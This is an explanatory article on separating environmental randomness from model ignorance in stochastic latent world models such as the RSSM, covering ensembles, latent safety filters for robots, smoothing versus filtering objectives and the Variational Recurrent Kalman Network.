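# Telling environmental randomness from model ignorance in stochastic latent world models

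## World models with random latents and the two kinds of uncertainty

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to compare actions before acting. Many world models are stochastic. Given a state and an action, they output a range of possible next states, with a probability for each. The range may be wide because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has too little data (epistemic uncertainty). The difference matters most where a safety system blocks actions whose outcomes the model cannot predict well. Blocking is sensible in a situation the training data never covered, but if the data covered the situation thousands of times and the outcomes are noisy, blocking mostly stops the robot from working.

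*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside the simulations such a model generates. Camera images are awkward to predict pixel by pixel, so world models for vision-based control usually compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how those numbers change.

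### The recurrent state-space model

The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) is the world model of the Dreamer family of agents. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for an earlier agent, PlaNet. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a dominant architecture for learning control from images.

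Its state combines a deterministic memory $h$, which a recurrent neural network updates at each step, with a random latent $z$, which the model samples from a probability distribution at each step. The PlaNet experiments indicated that good planning needs both. Without $z$, the model can represent only one future, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies. Without $h$, the model has trouble retaining information over many steps because all of it must pass through repeated random sampling. Such a model could learn to set some of its variances to zero and store information there, but training may not find that solution.

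With $a$ for the action and $o$ for the observation, one step of an RSSM runs as follows.

1. The memory update computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ from the previous memory, the previous latent and the last action. The same inputs always give the same memory.
2. The prior, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, is the distribution over the latent before the next observation arrives.
3. The posterior, $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, is the distribution over the same latent after an encoder network has processed the observation.
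4. The decoder, $p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, reconstructs the observation from the memory and the latent. Smaller networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

The observation reaches the memory only through the sampled latent, so whatever the encoder leaves out of $z$ is missing from all later steps.

Training adjusts all of these networks together to maximise

$$\sum_t \; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\big].$$

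The left-hand term increases with reconstruction accuracy. The right-hand term subtracts the KL divergence from posterior to prior, which measures how badly the prior matches the posterior and is zero when the two coincide. This penalty trains the prior to predict the encoder's output and discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable details. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the recorded observations.

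The third generation of the agent, DreamerV3, modifies this recipe slightly. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) split the KL term into two copies, one that trains the prior at full weight and one that trains the encoder at a tenth of that weight, and they switch both off once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). DreamerV3 also draws its latent from discrete categories instead of PlaNet's Gaussians, and mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both prior and posterior to keep training stable. Neither distribution can then become fully deterministic, so the prior keeps a little spread even in a perfectly predictable environment.

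Most of the prior's spread comes from the training objective. Suppose the same memory, which includes the last action, is sometimes followed by one observation and sometimes by another. The encoder produces a different posterior for each observation, but the prior depends only on the memory, so it is the same in both cases. The average KL divergence is smallest when the prior equals the average of the posteriors, or comes as close to it as its shape allows. Training therefore widens the prior until it covers both outcomes. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may serve the egg intact or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The robot cannot observe the amount of oil, so the model represents its effect as a wide prior.

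The width of the prior is only a rough gauge of the environment's randomness. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) reports that a simple model trained with the RSSM objective significantly overestimated the noise in a system whose noise level was known. The problem is more serious outside the training data, where the objective doesn't constrain the prior's width. The network still outputs a distribution there by extrapolating, and that distribution may be wide, or it may be narrow and wrong.

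### Why rollouts use only the prior

The encoder needs an observation to compute the posterior, and future observations are not available during planning. To evaluate an action, a planner therefore starts from the current posterior state, updates the memory with the proposed action, draws the next latent from the prior, and feeds that latent into the following step. This produces a latent rollout, which is a sequence of imagined states generated from the prior alone. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, states the same rule for its RSSM, with posterior samples where real observations exist and prior samples during rollouts. Rollouts take little compute because the model does not need to generate images. PlaNet evaluates thousands of action sequences at every time step in this way, and DreamerV3 trains its controller on imagined sequences 16 steps long.

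A rollout loses any information that the prior does not carry forward. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a driving simulator in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*. They trained a small classifier to detect from the latent state whether an obstacle lay ahead, and scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.85 on posterior states, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen. The study covers a single trained model. The classifier was also trained on posterior states, so part of the decline may reflect a mismatch between the classifier and the imagined states. However, the AUC kept falling at every depth they reported, which a fixed mismatch would not cause.

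A robot can check a prediction against the observation that follows, but only after it has acted. Any warning about an action the robot is still considering has to come from the predictions themselves.

### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the two kinds of uncertainty with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but further study won't help them predict the next coin flip.

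For a world model, aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty, given the model's inputs, that more recordings of the same situation through the same sensors would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is due to limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Total uncertainty includes both, since it is the full spread of the prediction after averaging over all the models that the data leave plausible. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain may be very sure of that figure, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note in an example from Kull and Flach, while a forecast of 20% may be a guess from limited records. The total uncertainty of a forecast is not enough to distinguish these cases.

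Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes the use of each term for several distinct mathematical quantities. For epistemic uncertainty alone, it lists definitions based on density, information and variance. Two methods described as measuring epistemic uncertainty may well be measuring different things.

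A single trained network outputs one distribution, and the width of that distribution doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and how much from the model's ignorance. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting weights, each predicting the next latent from the current latent and action. Berger and colleagues, for instance, train five such predictors beside an RSSM. Ensemble disagreement is how far the predictions differ for the same state and action. Where data are plentiful, the networks should converge on the same distribution, however wide it is, but where data are missing, nothing forces them to agree. Disagreement therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, on the assumption that the networks do converge in the first case and diverge in the second.

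### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter uses a monitor and fallback controller, both computed inside a world model, to override actions predicted to lead to failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) proposed it in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to write down as equations. In their hardware test, a robot arm must lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

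The designer first specifies the failure set. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns from them a function $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failed latent states. States with spilled sweets belong to this set. But an arm that has just yanked up the bottom of the bag may be past saving before the first sweet hits the table, so the filter also needs a safety value that looks ahead:

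$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \, \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim p(\cdot \mid z, a)}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid z,a)$ is the world model's prediction of the next latent. The maximum assumes the robot takes the safest available action from now on, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along the way, so a later recovery cannot cancel out a spill. A negative $V$ means the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. Solving for $V$ exactly is infeasible in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning on latent rollouts, with a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The same procedure also produces the fallback controller.

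At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's safety value exceeds a small margin $\delta$, the filter allows the action; otherwise it switches to the fallback controller. Nakamura and colleagues report that their filter cut safety violations by 63.6% compared with a base controller trained by imitation.

This construction depends entirely on the rollouts. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out that an optimistic world model may predict a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, and the safety value then inherits the mistake. For example, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the recordings never showed the car entering one of them. When a rollout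 steered the car into that region, the next predicted image showed it in a safe spot elsewhere, so the filter treated driving into the hazard as a way to escape it.

To address this, they expand the failure set to include not only the failures that the classifier recognises but also every transition whose estimated epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Such transitions are probably out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the model's training data. An unreliable prediction cannot justify calling an action safe, even though it does not prove that the action is dangerous. With the expanded set, the safety value steers the robot away from these transitions in advance, as it does from spills.

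The enlarged set can also be too large. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports that even a filter with a statistical limit on how often it accepts hazards can refuse many safe actions. A robot that keeps handing over to its fallback controller may never finish its task.

### Two cars

Two simulated cars separate the cases. Both have a position $(p_x, p_y)$ and a heading $\theta$, drive at a constant speed $v$, and accept one command, the turn rate $a$. Over a time step $\Delta t$ they move according to

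$$(p_x, p_y, \theta)_{t+1} = (p_x, p_y, \theta)_t + \Delta t\,\big(v\cos\theta_t,\; v\sin\theta_t,\; \delta_t a_t\big).$$

For car A, $\delta_t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, so a command to turn right sometimes turns the car left. Seo and Bajcsy use this car to study robust control, with a speed of 1 metre per second, steps of 0.05 seconds and turn rates of up to 1.25 radians per second. At full steering, each step turns the car about 3.6 degrees left or right. If the flip is a fair coin toss, no camera image reveals it in advance, and the training data contain thousands of flips from every part of the arena, then the best possible prediction is a 50% chance of each direction. Another million recordings would confirm those probabilities but would not make the direction of a turn easier to predict.

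For car B, $\delta_t$ is always $+1$, so the car moves exactly as commanded. The car is now heading into a strip of the arena that none of the recordings cover. The same law of motion holds there, but the data don't show this, so the networks have to extrapolate.

In an idealised ensemble of ten networks, all ten predict even odds of left and right for car A. For car B, five confidently predict a left turn and five confidently predict a right turn. The averaged prediction is even odds for both cars, so the total uncertainty is also the same. The two cases can be told apart only by comparing the individual networks' predictions, which match for car A and conflict for car B. This example is favourable for car B because the predictions conflict. All ten networks could instead have extrapolated to the same wrong answer, like the car's jump to safety in the rollout by Seo and colleagues.

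Car B also shows that whether more data reduces ignorance depends on where the data are collected. Further laps through the familiar part of the arena may not reduce the car's uncertainty about the strip, while a few passes through the strip would remove it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for an extreme case with two locations, where all the training data come from one location and are pure coin flips. No amount of that data reduces the uncertainty about the other location, but a single observation at the other location removes all of it. Car B's uncertainty is still ignorance in the ordinary sense, because someone who knew the rule for the strip would not be uncertain.

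A filter can misjudge each car. It may flag car A as unfamiliar if it adds every widely spread prediction to the failure set. Nearly every turn car A could make then counts as a hazard, even though the data cover the arena completely, and collecting more data will not help. Car A does need care near an obstacle, where a flipped command could cause a crash, but the model already predicts that possibility. In open space the flips do no harm.

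The filter may also treat car B as familiar and accept an action based on predictions that no data support. This can happen when a warning signal mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, even if it responds to both. Suppose an arena has a patch of ground that randomly flips the steering and, elsewhere, a strip where no driving was recorded. The designer sets the alarm threshold so that familiar driving rarely triggers it. Driving on the noisy patch is familiar, so the threshold has to be above the total uncertainty there. If the networks disagree only moderately about the strip, its total uncertainty stays below the threshold, and the car drives in without an alarm.

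## What the random latent in a recurrent state-space model encodes

The width of an RSSM's prior at a patch of ground depends on how noisy the ground is, but also on hidden causes, poor sensors, the assumed shape of the distribution, several training settings and the procedure by which the RSSM infers its latent states. Width here means variance if the latent is Gaussian and entropy if it is categorical. A designer who uses it to estimate the ground's noise will therefore pick up these other effects too.

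### What can widen the prior

Random transitions are the obvious cause. For example, Car A's random turns of 3.6 degrees left or right have a variance of about 13 square degrees.

As with the oil on the spatula, a hidden state can produce the same width without any randomness. Suppose a mechanism that the camera cannot see determined every flip of car A's steering by a fixed rule. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark of Atari games with added randomness, split the variance of the next state $s'$, given an observation $o$ and an action $a$, into two parts:

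$$\mathrm{Var}[s' \mid o,a] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{Var}[s' \mid s,a]\big] \;+\; \mathrm{Var}_{s}\big[\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s,a]\big].$$

Here $s$ is the true current state, which the observation may reveal only in part. The left-hand term is the randomness that would remain if the model were given $s$, and the right-hand term comes from uncertainty about $s$. All 13 square degrees belong to the left-hand term with real coin flips and to the right-hand term with the hidden mechanism, but the prior has the same width in both cases. An RSSM's memory can reduce the right-hand term only if earlier observations revealed the hidden state.

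Sensor noise makes the estimate of the current state uncertain, which makes predictions from that estimate uncertain too. The encoder may also store some of the noise in $z$ because this helps to reconstruct the image. The prior then has to account for noise that is unrelated to the robot's motion.

Scarce data can make the prior too narrow as well as too wide. If the only recorded flip at some spot sent car A to the left, a flexible network may learn a narrow prior for a left turn.

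What the random latent encodes also depends on the assumed distribution and the network's capacity. If a latent coordinate is always close to either −1 or +1, with equal probability, the best-fitting single Gaussian has a variance of about 1 and its highest density at 0, a value that never occurs. A categorical latent can represent the two outcomes separately. A network too small to learn a complicated but deterministic rule has to model whatever it cannot predict as noise.

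Some of the prior's width comes from training settings alone. DreamerV3's 1-nat cutoff lets the prior be 4.4 times as wide as the posterior in a single Gaussian dimension, if the other dimensions match, before the KL penalty starts to narrow it. DreamerV3's 1% uniform mixture keeps the prior's entropy above about 4 bits, out of a maximum of 160, for a latent made of 32 variables with 32 categories each.

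The wrong loss function can even remove the width altogether. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, reproduced a world model for a four-legged robot whose networks output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The released code samples a prediction $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and penalises its squared distance from the recorded value $y$. On average that penalty is

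$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu - y)^2\big] + \sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma = 0$ however noisy $y$ is. Singh confirmed the collapse on synthetic data with a known amount of noise. The model is a recurrent ensemble and not an RSSM, whose KL term does reward a suitable width. Even so, the paper that introduced this ensemble had described its learned variance as capturing aleatoric uncertainty effectively.

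### Beliefs that later observations cannot revise

The inference scheme is a less obvious source of width. Becker and Neumann analysed it in 2022, when the main examples of RSSMs were PlaNet and the early Dreamer agents. Their argument rests on the difference between filtering and smoothing. A filter estimates the state at time $t$ from observations up to $t$, while a smoother also uses later observations and so can correct an earlier estimate. A robot in operation can only filter. During training the whole recording is available, but an RSSM still infers each latent from the past and the present observation alone.

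They illustrate the consequence with an example in which a stranger tells you that a box contains a hamster, and you have no reason to doubt it. Then the lid opens and a cat climbs out. The sensible conclusion is that the box held a cat from the start and the stranger was lying or mistaken. If you could not revise your first belief, you would have to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. An RSSM likewise cannot revise an earlier latent when a new observation contradicts it, so whenever this happens, its transition model has to assign more probability to unlikely changes.

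The two training objectives show where this happens. With actions and the deterministic memory left out of the notation, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSSM}} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{q(z_t \mid o_{\le t})}\big[\ln p(o_t \mid z_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(z_{t-1} \mid o_{\le t-1})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\big)\Big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{q(z_t \mid o_{\le T})}\big[\ln p(o_t \mid z_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(z_{t-1} \mid o_{\le T})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, o_{\ge t})\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\big)\Big],$$

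where $T$ is the last step of the recording.

| Part of the objective | RSSM | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Latent that reconstructs $o_t$ | inferred from observations up to $t$ | inferred from the whole recording |
| Earlier latent $z_{t-1}$, where the transition starts | inferred from observations up to $t-1$ | inferred from the whole recording |
| Posterior over $z_t$ that the prior should match | uses $z_{t-1}$ and $o_t$ | uses $z_{t-1}$, $o_t$ and everything later |
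| Prior | $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})$ | the same |

The width of the learned transition distribution depends most on the earlier latent. A Gaussian transition model minimises the KL term when its variance equals the average squared gap between the new latent and the value predicted from the old one. For example, suppose a robot's position drifts at random with a variance of 0.01 square metres per step, and each recording consists of a blurred image followed by a sharp one. The latent sampled after the blurred image has an independent position error with variance 0.025, and the sharp image then determines the new position. The gap between the two latents has a variance of 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035, which the RSSM learns as the transition noise. A smoother would also use the sharp image to correct the first position.

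The wide prior is right for a single step, because the next position differs from the sampled latent with a variance of 0.035. After 15 steps, the true position differs from the starting latent with a variance of 0.025 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.175, since the initial error counts only once. But in a rollout the model adds that error at every step and arrives at 15 × 0.035 = 0.525, three times the correct value. Berger and colleagues distinguish latent rollouts from one-step predictions that restart from a posterior state each time. In this example, checking only one-step predictions would not reveal this error.

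The log-probability of a recording equals the training bound plus the KL divergence from the inferred distribution over latents to the exact one, so the bound is tight when the two distributions match. The exact distribution depends on later observations, so an RSSM generally cannot match it, even for a linear system with Gaussian noise, where a smoother can. Becker and Neumann acknowledge that no model built from deep networks has a tight bound in practice, so they treat the RSSM's limitation as a sign of a badly specified inference scheme and use an experiment to measure its effect on the learned model.

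Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, had already studied the general problem and listed PlaNet among the affected models. An encoder that cannot see the future must give the same posterior to all recordings with the same past. The best shared posterior is a compromise that may lie between the true posteriors, where none of them puts much probability. They prove that a model trained this way generally differs from the one that fits the data best, but they do not prove that its transitions will be too noisy. They also identify two cases in which the gap disappears: deterministic dynamics, and observations that reveal the state completely. Common robot simulators have deterministic dynamics, which may be why earlier comparisons found little benefit from smoothing.

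### The linear-Gaussian test

Becker and Neumann measured the effect in a system whose noise they had set. The system has no actions, and its four-dimensional state follows a slightly damped oscillation. Each transition adds Gaussian noise with variance 0.01, and each observation shows the state with added noise of variance 0.025. They generated 1,000 sequences of length 50 and trained models with both objectives, using ten random seeds.

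The models learned only the 16 entries of the transition matrix and a single transition variance, which started at 1. Everything else in the generative model stayed at its true value. For the RSSM objective, a small neural network computed the posterior, because no exact solution exists. Smoothing was tested with both an exact calculation and a neural network that processed the observations in reverse order.

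The smoothing objective recovered the true variance of 0.01, while the RSSM objective produced one that Becker and Neumann call "much larger" (they plot it but do not give the value). Smoothing also learned a transition matrix about ten times closer to the true one. The RSSM estimated the hidden states less accurately than an ordinary filter that knew the true system, so the lack of future observations does not fully account for its errors. The exact and neural smoothers performed alike, so using a neural network for inference does not explain the difference.

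This is clear evidence that the objective can inflate the noise, but the experiment leaves out two features of a full RSSM. It has no deterministic memory, and it fixes the relation between states and observations, so each latent has to represent the true state. A learned encoder has more freedom. In the box example, it could store "a stranger says hamster" instead of "hamster", and a cat may then follow without the model having to represent a hamster turning into a cat. The linear test cannot show how much excess noise remains in a model that learns its own latent space from images, which has to be measured separately.

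### Excess noise as a regulariser

Becker and Neumann argue that RSSMs benefit in control from overestimating transition noise. A world model is trained to predict observations, but its agent is judged by the reward it earns. As the agent improves, it also visits states that the earlier data did not cover, where confidently wrong predictions can lead it away from useful actions. Other methods address this by explicitly estimating epistemic uncertainty, often with an ensemble. In their view, the excess transition noise in an RSSM has a similar effect, because a model that assigns more probability to unlikely events is less likely to be confidently wrong.

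Their ablations test this by removing the supposed cause. In a change called smoothing, a recurrent network runs backwards through the recording and passes information about later observations to the RSSM's encoder. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, such as making a two-legged figure walk, where the highest possible return is 1,000. Smoothing lowered the average of the final returns listed for each task from 772 to 574 on six tasks with PlaNet's planner, and from 695 to 578 on eight tasks with Dreamer's learned controller.

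They then tried to replace the lost regularisation with Monte Carlo dropout, a way to represent epistemic uncertainty that takes little computation. It switches off a random 10% of the network's units on each pass, so repeated passes act like a set of slightly different models. Dropout made almost no difference to the ordinary RSSM, and it raised the smoothing version's score only to 583 with PlaNet and 603 with Dreamer.

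The drop in performance fits Becker and Neumann's account, but dropout's failure to repair it is harder for that account to explain. If the model lacked only a guard against overconfidence, dropout should have recovered much of the lost performance. They suggest that the additional backward network was itself a poor design. That may be true, but then the drop could also have come from the design rather than the missing noise. None of these experiments changes the transition variance while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so the regularisation claim remains a plausible hypothesis.

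Even if the hypothesis is correct, the excess noise would be a poor warning signal for a safety filter. It arises where later observations often contradict earlier estimates, which tends to happen where the sensors work badly. A dimly lit corridor that is well covered in the training data could therefore get a wider prior than a bright room that the robot has never entered.

### The Variational Recurrent Kalman Network

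As a remedy, Becker and Neumann propose a different model, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN), which handles the two kinds of uncertainty with separate components. It handles aleatoric uncertainty with the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a state from noisy measurements, and the matching smoother. It represents epistemic uncertainty with dropout in the transition network.

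1. An encoder turns each image into a short vector and a variance for every entry. An image that hides the ball should give a large variance for the ball's position.
2. The Kalman update combines this vector with the current prediction and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller variance.
3. A network takes the updated mean and the action and outputs a linear transition with its own noise variance. Because the transition is linear in the latent, the model can calculate the next prediction exactly, without sampling.
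4. At the end of the recording, a backward pass revises all the earlier estimates. This pass follows from the filter's equations and adds no trainable parameters.

The VRKN has no deterministic memory. When it controls a robot, it skips the backward pass and works as a filter.

Becker and Neumann tested it on the standard tasks and on harder versions of four of them. In the occlusion tests, drifting discs or sliding walls covered parts of the image. In the missing-observation tests, the model received an image only every four to eight steps. The sensor-fusion tests had the same gaps, but the model received part of the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, at every step. Some versions also added random noise to the actions. The table gives plain averages of the final returns they list for each task.

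| Setting | Tasks | VRKN | RSSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, PlaNet planner | 6 | 762 | 772 |
| Standard, Dreamer controller | 8 | 715 | 695 |
| Disc occlusions, noisy actions | 4 | 557 | 510 |
| Wall occlusions, noisy actions | 4 | 752 | 685 |
| Missing images | 4 | 543 | 397 |
| Missing images, noisy actions | 4 | 497 | 295 |
| Sensor fusion | 4 | 738 | 637 |
| Sensor fusion, noisy actions | 4 | 653 | 487 |

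The two models perform about equally well on the standard tasks, which are almost deterministic. The VRKN needs dropout to achieve this. Without it, its average falls to 701 with PlaNet's planner and to 524 with Dreamer's controller. On the harder versions, the VRKN does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, although some of the margins are small relative to the variation between runs.

The VRKN's largest relative gain over the RSSM came with missing images and noisy actions, as the theory predicts. While images are missing, the estimate drifts from the true state, and the next image reveals all the accumulated error. An RSSM has to attribute that error to the last transition, whereas a smoother can spread it over every step since the previous image. Reconstructed images from one sequence offer a further hint. Neither the cup nor the ball was visible at first, yet the RSSM's reconstructions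 showed them moving with no visual evidence of motion, while the VRKN's estimate hardly changed.

These results show that the VRKN is the better model under poor sensing, but they don't isolate the reason, because the VRKN differs from the RSSM in its memory, encoder and use of dropout as well as its inference. Its ability to skip its update when no image arrives can be ruled out as the explanation, since a version that received the same "no image" flag as the RSSM did about as well. The image-based tests measure reward, and Becker and Neumann do not report whether the learned variances match the true noise in those tests.

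*KalMamba* (Becker, Freymuth and Neumann, 2024) kept the Kalman smoothing and the dropout but replaced the transition network with Mamba, an architecture that processes long sequences in parallel. In preliminary experiments on control tasks, KalMamba performed almost as well as the RSSM and the VRKN and trained much faster. The paper repeated the criticism of the RSSM's bound but did not measure its noise again.

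### Categorical latents and later Dreamer versions

The 2022 experiments used Gaussian latents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that DreamerV2 introduced categorical latents and new weights for the KL term. Neither change lets the model revise an earlier latent, because the encoder still receives no later observations. The DreamerV3-based models of Seo and colleagues use the same filtering scheme, with Gaussian latents for their simulated car and categorical ones for their robot arm. The argument about the box therefore still applies, though with categorical latents the error appears as excess probability on the wrong categories rather than excess variance. It is less clear whether the effect is large in these models.

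The most direct later test found the opposite error. Barsainyan and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and STORM, a similar world model built on a transformer, on the Atari game BankHeist. In a modified version, each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of teleporting the player to another city. They repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in both versions and compared the variance of the game's states with the variance the models predicted. In the DreamerV3 runs, teleportation raised the game's variance by about 299 but the predicted variance by only 0.005. For STORM, the increases were 324 and 0.012.

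Neither model's predictions seem to reflect much of the added randomness, but the test is narrow. A run of 1,000 steps contains one teleport on average. The player stays in the new city after a teleport, so the variance over the run includes everything that happens there, whereas an accurate one-step prediction would only need to give the jump a probability of 0.1%. The comparison is also of predicted states, not the width of the latent prior. The result is compatible with Becker and Neumann's, because a model could add too much noise to poorly observed ordinary transitions and still miss an event that was rare in its training data.

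Seo and colleagues report in an appendix that the distribution predicted by an RSSM does not faithfully capture the aleatoric uncertainty of the dynamics. They present this as an empirical finding, but give no figures and don't say whether the distribution was usually too wide or too narrow. They attribute the mismatch to training, which shapes the random latent to produce useful samples of the next state but doesn't require its spread to match the noise in the world. Partly for this reason, their safety filter takes its uncertainty estimates from separate networks, trained on the latents after the RSSM is finished.

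## Irreducible relative to which model and which observations

A sensor that measured the oil on the spatula would narrow an RSSM's prior for the fried egg, but more recordings from the same camera would not. Whether the uncertainty in that prior is "irreducible" therefore depends on what the designer is allowed to change.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman tie both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to the inputs, the outputs, the set of models the learner can choose from, and the distribution that generates the data. In their illustration, two classes of data points overlap when the learner sees only one feature of each point. This overlap creates aleatoric uncertainty that more points can't remove. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely, but a model with more features is harder to fit, so epistemic uncertainty rises until the learner gets more data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on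 calibrating classifiers, gives the rule of thumb that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more measured features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

### Four cases

Suppose a robot has to predict what its camera will show next.

Before anyone tosses a fair coin, the best prediction is even odds, and nothing the robot can do will improve it. The only exception Hüllermeier and Waegeman allow is Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle.

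When a tossed coin lies under a cup, the odds are the same as before the toss, but the outcome is already fixed. An observer can learn it by lifting the cup, but not by studying recordings of other tosses.

Wet and dry patches of floor may look alike until something slides on them. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, make this point about a world model that predicts how a robot will push a block. The model's input is the last three camera frames, so it could identify friction only from motion across frames, and it could not predict an unobserved shove at all. Khan and Šiljak add that a quantity the model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise to that model, even if it is reducible in principle. A longer history might therefore help, but only if the training data include floors with different friction. In this model's data, contact between the pusher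 and the block was always frictionless, and more such data would not train a network to recognise grip.

**A pseudo-random screen.** Suppose a hidden program stores a number $x$ from 0 to 15 and updates it every frame by the rule $x \leftarrow (5x+3) \bmod 16$. The screen is light when $x$ is 8 or more and dark otherwise, so it is light half the time, and the pattern looks irregular. A model that sees only the current frame can at best assign probability 5/8 to the next frame looking the same. That leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty per frame, however much data the model trains on. But each run of five frames occurs at only one point in the 16-frame cycle, so a model that sees five frames can predict all the later ones. It could learn to do this from 21 frames. Practical generators have far more internal states, and cryptographic ones are designed so that no feasible computation can predict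 their output. A learner has to treat that output like coin tosses, even though the program is deterministic.

| Situation | More training data | Another sensor | Longer history | A look around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin not yet tossed | no | no | no | no |
| Coin under a cup | no | if it detects the coin through the cup | if it includes the landing | yes, under the cup |
| Floor with unknown friction | if the data include different floors | yes, such as a force sensor | if something has already slid on this floor | no, but a test push works |
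| Pseudo-random screen | if the network can represent the rule | if it reads the program's stored number | yes, up to five frames | no |

### Unknown parameters and hidden states

A robot facing the cup may have a perfect model. It knows how coins land and what lifting a cup does, but it doesn't know which side of this coin is up. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the true rule of motion, $s$ the present state of the world, $D$ the training data, $h$ the model's memory of the current episode, $a$ the next action and $o'$ the next observation. The chain rule for entropy then gives

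$$H[o' \mid h,a,D] \;=\; I(o';\theta \mid h,a,D) \;+\; I(o';s \mid h,a,\theta,D) \;+\; H[o' \mid s,a,\theta].$$

The mutual information $I(o';\theta)$ is how much the entropy of $o'$ would fall, on average, if $\theta$ were known, and likewise for $s$. The terms on the right are uncertainty due to unknown parameters, uncertainty due to the hidden state, and noise that remains even when both are known. In their idealised form, a coin toss, a lifted cup and car B's unrecorded strip each have one bit of total uncertainty. That bit is all noise for the toss, all hidden-state uncertainty for the cup, and all parameter uncertainty for car B. Suitable training data reduce the parameter term, while observations during the episode reduce the hidden-state term.

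Researchers disagree about whether to call the variance due to unobserved state epistemic or aleatoric. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) splits the variance of an outcome in the same way as the Atari benchmark STORI and labels this part epistemic. Under a definition that holds the sensors fixed, it is aleatoric.

A trained RSSM stores what it has learned about the rule of motion in its network weights, which stay fixed during operation. Its information about the present state is in the memory and the random latent, which change with every frame. Whether the robot imagines lifting the cup or tossing the coin, the prior has to cover both heads and tails, and retraining will not narrow it. If the robot actually lifts the cup, the posterior settles on one side, and the memory can retain the result. The prior for a second look is then narrow, while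 the prior for a second toss is as wide as before.

An ensemble doesn't separate these cases either, since well-trained networks would all predict even odds for both. A robot that explores only where its networks' predictions differ would not look under the cup.

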